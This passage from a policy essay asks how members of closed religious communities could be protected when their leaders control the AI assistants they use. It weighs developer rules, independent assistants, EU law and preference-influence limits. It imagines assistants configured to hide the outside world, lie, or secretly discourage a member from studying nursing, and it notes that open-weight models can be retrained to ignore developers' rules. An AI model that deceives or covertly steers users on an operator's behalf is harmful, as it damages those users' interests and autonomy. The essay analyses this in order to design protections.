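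Leaders also have to let members earn a living. According to Spiriton, the Ger Hasidic movement has forbidden followers to talk to chatbots, even for work, but allows some filtered tools that produce technical material. A 32-year-old man from another strict community said his friends had removed their filters because the filters made AI useless for their jobs. If AI made everyone rich enough not to work, as Shlegeris assumes, leaders could more easily refuse to make exceptions for work.

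So far, filters on general-purpose models look closer to the leaky filter that favours the critic than to the one that lets through one member in a thousand each year. A community might block more with a model trained only on material it had approved, because users can't extract facts that the model never learned.

Malki, a 21-year-old who left a closed Hasidic community in Israel, is the best example of what the critic had in mind. She had learned as a child that the outside world was monstrous, and for a long time she didn't dare contact the organisations that help people leave. When her parents tried to marry her off quickly, she started asking an AI about everyday matters, and later about work, relationships and how to tell her parents she was leaving. She told Spiriton that she couldn't imagine having left without it. But unlike Leah, who has never thought about leaving, Malki was already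 thinking about it when she first used the AI.

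## Safeguards for members who have no wish to leave

Malki got help from an AI because she was already thinking of leaving. Most protections for members of closed communities work only for people who are already thinking of leaving. A woman has to call a shelter before it can offer her a bed, and she has to apply for a resettlement grant to get one. Leah, who grew up in Barrow and has never wished to leave, would never use either.

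A safeguard for Leah has to reach her without her looking for it. It should also let her decide how to live, since outsiders who decide for her would be doing much the same as Barrow's leaders did. It also matters whether Barrow could survive the safeguard, because Tom chose to live there after comparing two lives, and he can't if it no longer exists. These aims conflict. Moving Leah to the city is the surest way to show her another life, but it takes the decision away from her. Leaving her alone is safest for Barrow, but then the safeguard doesn't reach her.

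### A free ticket and a compulsory class

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to combine strict communities with protection for their children in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group that wants to found a colony. Conservative Christians can allow only wholesome films on their island, and dieters can ban open boxes of doughnuts. A central government called UniGov stops the islands from invading or polluting one another and does little else. Alexander notes that Nozick had proposed something similar.

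Alexander's test case is a group of Christians who found "Christiantopia", where one couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she wants to leave, she can go to a UniGov embassy, which flies her out for free. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns down the city. Alexander thinks this is nowhere near enough, because a child may be too young to know that she can leave, or may have learned that leaving would make her evil or a traitor to her family. UniGov therefore also sends a representative to teach every child a class, whatever other schooling they get. The children learn about the other islands, find out where to ask for a ticket, and get a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world".

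But UniGov also promises each community control over its contact with outsiders, including how much outside information it receives. No island may broadcast to another that doesn't want to listen, and nobody may bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without them. The compulsory class breaks this promise by forcing more outside information on communities than they want.

Both rules come from the idea that surroundings change what people want. Alexander's evidence is tobacco billboards and his own failure to resist free doughnuts at work. If he is right, adults have a good reason to want control over their surroundings. Children also have a good reason to want protection from what adults do with that control, as in the case of the Christiantopia founders' daughter, who never agreed to the charter her parents accepted.

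UniGov could remove the formal contradiction by letting adults limit what reaches themselves without letting them control everything that reaches their children. The practical problem would remain. Barrow's elders could put up with a class that only listed islands and gave an embassy's address, but Leah would probably forget it by harvest. If the class brought in people from those islands and let the children question them for years, Leah might start to see another life as possible, but Barrow could fairly complain that this was the outside influence UniGov had promised to keep out.

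An hour of lessons a week, 40 weeks a year, adds up to 400 hours over ten years, about 0.7% of a child's waking time. That might still matter, since a few hours of religious education a week seem to have affected West Germans' adult beliefs. But those pupils lived in an open society, whereas Leah would go home to parents who could explain why the teacher was wrong, and a community-run AI could give her a rebuttal to every lesson.

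*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, asks who would teach the class and who would decide its contents. The question is serious even for readers who accept the wizard, because no description of the world counts as "non-brainwashed" for everyone. A devout parent might say that listing her faith among forty options already teaches her daughter something false about it. UniGov could make the class fairer by letting each island, including Barrow, write the lesson about itself.

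According to the same critique, communities would not survive free exit. People would leave at the first quarrel or threat of punishment, until most islands held one or two residents. This seems unlikely, because a free ticket doesn't replace the family and friends a person leaves behind. The critique's prediction that some people would stay on oppressive islands for the goods produced there is more convincing.

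Alexander hopes that islands will treat people better if anyone can threaten to leave. As Barrow shows, that threat isn't credible if members never want to leave. Alexander's example of a lesbian atheist in Christiantopia also makes UniGov's job look easier than it is, because she hardly needs a class to notice that she doesn't fit in.

### Schooling minimums and whether a community survives them

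A state can also set minimum standards for every school while letting communities hire their own teachers. Such standards reach all the pupils in schools that comply, whether or not they want to leave. But learning arithmetic would mainly help Leah earn a living outside, and wouldn't give her much reason to think about living there. Lessons about how other people live would do more to make her think about it, but a closed community is most likely to resist those lessons. Reading falls somewhere in between, because a girl who reads well can use any book the elders fail to keep out.

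Communities often say that outside schooling would destroy them. Whether it would depends on the size of their families as well as on how many children leave. Suppose couples have *c* children on average, a share *r* of those children join as adults, and nobody joins from outside. If everyone who joins marries another member, each generation will be *r* × *c* / 2 times the size of the last. The table compares the Amish rate of 85% with the 77% that Hungerman's Canadian estimate would imply after two more years of school:

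| Children per couple | 85% join | 77% join |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.55 times as large | 2.31 times as large |
| 2.5 | 1.06 times as large | 0.96 times as large |

A community with six children per couple would keep growing unless fewer than a third of them joined. One with 2.5 would go from slow growth to slow decline. So some communities that fear extinction would merely grow more slowly, though others may be right to worry. (A community might also respond by becoming a nicer place to live, which would raise *r* again.)

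### Time outside without having to ask for it

The Amish let teenagers try some of the outside world during rumspringa, and a state could offer something similar by paying for any eighteen-year-old to spend a year elsewhere. Few contented members would accept. In Barrow, a girl who applied would be telling everyone that she was thinking of leaving, which people there don't consider decent.

A compulsory year away would solve this problem by sending everyone, but it would also force a devout woman to leave her sister, her neighbours and her Sunday singing. She could object that even if she can go back afterwards, an official has still decided how she will spend a year of her life, and that he wouldn't make Clare, who grew up in the city, spend a year obeying Barrow's elders.

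Short, routine contact is less intrusive. If every pupil in the district takes her final exams in the next town and stays there for a week, Leah can go without wanting to leave her community, and nobody can accuse her of wanting to. A week is far too short to show her what living there would be like, but it might be long enough for her to meet a nurse.

Ben-Porath would do more for adults. She thinks the state should keep narrow exit rights that protect basic human rights, and add "entrance paths" into general society. Theorists typically assume that people must be autonomous before they can exit, and often expect public schools to make them so. Under Ben-Porath's proposal, the state only has to make the wider society easier for Leah to enter, without first making her autonomous.

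Entrance paths can be useful even to a member who has no wish to leave, because she can enter the wider society while staying in her community. Leah likes looking after sick neighbours. If the hospital ran a part-time nursing course and let its students live anywhere, she could take it without leaving Barrow. She might come home with a useful qualification and never think of leaving, but after a year among the other students she might also have something to compare Barrow with.

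This is among the most promising ways to reach a contented member, because it appeals to something she already wants. It also leaves every decision to her. But Barrow's elders could forbid her to enrol, and she would probably obey. They would have less reason to object if they needed a nurse, but leaders who depend on women's unpaid work might not let her spend two days a week elsewhere.

Entrance paths could also help Leah indirectly. If a friend left and did well, Leah might hear of it and start to doubt that the outside world ruins people. The "lost boys" of the FLDS probably strengthened that belief among those who stayed.

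### What AI developers let a community withhold

If a community builds its assistant on a large company's model, the company's own rules might protect members. In the online debate about Shlegeris's essay, one participant claimed that the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already prevent anyone from using AI to keep believers in the dark, since they arguably require models to be objective. Another replied that OpenAI's rules permit most of what Shlegeris describes. On this view, leaders who write the model's instructions can keep unwelcome information from members, and OpenAI means to let parents teach their children what they like about the age of the Earth. (This second participant admitted to not being an expert on such rules.)

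OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which record changes up to August 2026, list the levels of authority from highest to lowest as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root rules "cannot be overridden in any conversation". If Barrow's elders build an app on an OpenAI model, they are the developers and Leah is a user, so the model should generally follow their instructions over hers. A rule that the model must give a balanced picture would protect her only if it ranked above the elders' instructions.

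OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists "empower developers and users" as one of the company's goals. Developers and users usually want the same thing. For example, a shop and its customers both want the shop's chatbot to find the right shoes. Empowering both is much harder when the developer wants the user never to think about something.

OpenAI describes its Root-level rule "Respect real-world ties" as discouraging behaviour that "could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". The rule's examples concern emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Barrow's assistant could follow the rule and still keep Leah in Barrow, for instance by telling her to put the phone away and visit her sister. OpenAI's principles for teenagers have a similar gap. When a model finds a credible risk to a teenager, it should encourage her to involve parents, guardians,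 other trusted adults or professionals. This is sensible for most families, but if her parents are planning to marry her off at sixteen, only someone outside the community is likely to help.

*Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses withholding more directly. Claude should treat an operator, meaning whoever deploys the model in a product, roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume there is a decent reason and comply. When operators and users want different things, Claude should usually side with the operator, but it should not deceive users or withhold information "in ways that damage their interests".

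Some defaults also hold whatever the operator says. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere". It should not manipulate them against their own interests, or deceive them in ways that they would object to. Barrow's elders might give it any of these instructions:

- *Discuss only scripture, farming and schoolwork.* Claude would probably comply, as it would for an airline, but it should tell Leah when a question is off limits.
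- *Tell members that outsiders would kill them.* Claude should refuse, because this is a harmful lie. The rule would have protected Miriam.
- *When a member asks about nursing, spend a month quietly putting her off.* Claude should refuse if Leah would object to this on learning of it, which she probably would.
- *Never mention how people live elsewhere.* This is the hardest instruction to classify, because the answer depends on whether keeping Leah ignorant damages her interests.

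The elders would say that ignorance serves her interests because it may save her soul. Claude can't apply the rule without taking a view on whether they're right, just as nobody could decide whether Denby's elders wronged Esther without a view of what children are owed.

Neither side of the debate was quite right. Anthropic's rules forbid much of what is most alarming in Shlegeris's scenario, including lies and hidden manipulation, but a community could still set up an assistant that is kind and truthful but says nothing about the outside world. OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions take priority also gives elders considerable freedom to limit what an assistant tells members. They would have less if the ban on harmful silence covered keeping members ignorant of other ways of life.

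For a contented member, the most useful of these rules may be the one that requires the assistant to admit what it can't discuss. If Leah asks how nurses train and the assistant says it can't talk about that here, she learns that there is something to find out. But the rule helps only if she asks and has somewhere else to go. Esther has never heard of another way of life, so she may never ask a question that triggers the rule.

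The rules also bind only some models, and imperfectly. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines and customise. A community with one good programmer could train such a model to ignore the company's wishes, so developers' rules can't prevent a sealed community, though they make one harder to build.

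### Someone else to ask

Anthropic's rule about seeking help elsewhere would be more useful if members always had somewhere else to turn. A state could guarantee everyone private access to an assistant that their community had not set up. If elders check phones, the state could put a terminal in the post office or the clinic.

Leah has no reason to use such a terminal, and a right to use it wouldn't give her one. The state could therefore also require Barrow's assistant to mention the independent assistant whenever it declines a question, and to connect her if she wants. Her curiosity about nursing would then be enough reason to use it, even though she has no wish to leave.

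The independent assistant could try to change Esther's mind, as the critic who put his hopes in honest chatbots imagined. Since AI has already beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds, this would give outsiders a powerful way to decide how she should live. An assistant that only answered her questions, gave its sources and mentioned facts in Barrow's favour would respect her more, but it would also do less for her, because she doesn't know what to ask. As a compromise, it might ask once whether she would like to hear how people live in other places, and drop the subject if she says no.

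An assistant that is independent of the elders can still be biased. The filtered model in Israel, for example, gave answers that favored the army over the rabbis. Access to several assistants, including some run by other religious groups, could give members a little protection. Nobody knows how many communities would survive if their members had that access.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

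Most of these safeguards cannot help Leah until she does something, even if it is only asking a question. A limit on what leaders may do with AI does not require her to act. One such limit is in the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour.

The prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate prohibition, which might help children, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

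These conditions fit a single deception much better than a lifetime of influence. Suppose Barrow's assistant falsely tells Leah that the hospital takes no students from religious communities, so she doesn't apply. She has made a decision because of a lie, and a regulator could argue that losing a career is a significant harm. But if the assistant has kept the idea of another life from ever occurring to her, it is hard to name a decision the assistant changed. The regulator would have to treat staying as a decision and show that she would have left without the assistant. Barrow's leaders could point out that hardly anyone left before the community had an assistant.

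The ban might also miss some of the most important users. The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of those who deploy it. A father who sets up a filter at home may therefore not be covered by the ban, although the company that sold it to him would be.

Even so, a ban of this kind has an advantage over safeguards that depend on Leah's curiosity, because it restricts what other people do to her without prescribing how she should live. A community could easily continue under such a ban unless it needed deception to keep its members.

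### Limits on how an assistant changes its user

A more ambitious approach would limit how far an assistant may change what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI developers should stop treating human preferences as fixed targets, because AI systems help to form the preferences they serve. In their model, a person has preferences and beliefs that change over time, partly because of what an AI does and partly because of how designers and institutions present it. They propose five limits on how it may change her:

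- *Inner coherence*: the AI should not create too much conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she should not look back and reject how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.
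- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits would do a lot to protect someone whose chatbot has turned her against her friends, but they work less well for Leah. Her wants, goals and values already agree with one another, so Barrow's assistant easily passes the coherence test. An honest assistant that got her wondering about nursing might do worse on the test, because it would create a conflict she didn't have. Leah would also endorse her life when she looked back on it, but her endorsement would rest on preferences that Barrow's assistant had helped to form, which is also a problem for Frankfurt's account of autonomy.

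The limit on factual errors would protect Miriam from being told that outsiders are killers. It wouldn't cover Leah's belief that decent people don't leave, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement. It wouldn't clearly help Esther either, because an assistant could avoid mentioning other places without making her beliefs less accurate.

Bounded influence is the most interesting of the five for a closed community, and everything in it depends on the baseline. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences we expect her to have with the assistant and those we expect under the baseline. The assistant is acceptable only if the total stays within a budget *B*:

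Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

(A cap also limits each Δ(*t*) to prevent sudden changes.) Suppose we could score Leah's openness to another life from 0 to 10, and measured it once a year for ten years. She would score 2 each year if she grew up in Barrow without AI and 6 if she grew up there with a good library. Barrow's assistant would keep her at 1, and an independent assistant would keep her at 5. Let *B* be 20.

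| Total influence over ten years | Baseline: Barrow without AI | Baseline: Barrow with a good library |
|---|---|---|
| Barrow's assistant | 10, acceptable | 50, not acceptable |
| Independent assistant | 30, not acceptable | 10, acceptable |

Changing the baseline reverses the result. If the baseline is how Barrow would have raised Leah anyway, the rule protects the elders' assistant and forbids the assistant that might have told her about nursing.

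Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this difficulty. They say the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination. In their view, deciding which changes count as improvements requires further moral commitments. They present the model as a sketch and leave the choice of baseline, the size of the budget and the measurement of preferences to later work.

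Empowerment under uncertainty could be more useful to Leah if an assistant treated her wish to stay as untested, since she has never compared her life with another. Otherwise, an assistant that knew her well would be very confident that she wants to stay, and would see little need to keep other options open. Treating her wish as untested would give it a reason to mention the nursing course and leave the decision to her. Kanwal and Tran don't propose this, though it fits their concern for people's future options.

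### Is it illiberal to make everyone reflect in the same way?

Shlegeris finds it illiberal to make every AI follow one mandated policy on how its users should reflect and change their minds. To enforce such a policy, a state might have to ban assistants that many believers want, because the state disapproves of how those believers would like to think. Shlegeris also doubts that AI companies should decide how much of society people need to see.

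This is a strong objection to writing a single baseline into every assistant, because an official would then decide what Leah would have wanted if all had gone well. It also counts against an assistant that keeps arguing with her until she gives up her faith.

The objection that safeguards impose an approved way of living is weaker against rules about what one person may do to another. A liberal state can let Tom choose an assistant that shields his faith from doubt, but forbid Barrow's leaders from choosing that assistant for Leah while hiding what it does. States already let people cancel contracts they signed because of fraud, and few people think this dictates how to shop. A state could require assistants not to lie to members about important facts or steer them in secret, to disclose which topics they won't discuss, and to let members ask someone else. None of these rules would require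 Leah to reflect on anything.

Shlegeris could answer that parents choose nearly everything for small children, sometimes secretly. He would be right that the reply works better for adults. For children, it needs something like Feinberg's idea that adults hold certain rights in trust for them. A state might leave parents in charge of a six-year-old's assistant but let a sixteen-year-old consult another one in private. The exact age would be somewhat arbitrary, as it is for driving. Parents who think a sixteen-year-old girl should hear nothing about the outside world would lose something they care about, so the rule isn't neutral between them and their critics. But it would impose much less on them than a required course of reflection, and their daughter wouldn't have to use the second assistant.

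In the table below, a safeguard counts as reaching a member if it could show her something new, or stop others from deceiving her, before she has any wish to leave. It counts even if she never leaves.

| Proposal | Does it reach a member with no wish to leave? | Does it leave her to decide how to live? | Could the community survive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free passage out | No | Yes | Usually |
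| Compulsory class about other communities | Yes, in childhood, if it is more than a list | Mostly, but someone has to write the syllabus | Probably |
| Schooling minimums | Yes, though basic skills alone give her little reason to consider another life | Mostly | Depends on family size and on how many leave |
| Optional year outside | Rarely | Yes | Probably |
| Compulsory year outside | Yes | Not during that year | Uncertain |
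| Routine short stays in town | Yes, briefly | Mostly | Probably |
| Entrance paths for adults | Yes, if she can use them without leaving | Yes | Probably |
| AI developers' rules | Partly, but leaders can avoid them by running their own model | Yes | Yes |
| Guaranteed independent assistant | Yes, if the community's own assistant has to mention it | Yes, if it answers questions and doesn't campaign | Unknown |
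| EU ban on manipulative AI | Yes, but lifelong influence is hard to prove | Yes | Yes, unless it relies on deception |
| *Constructive Alignment* | Depends on the baseline | Depends on who chooses the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
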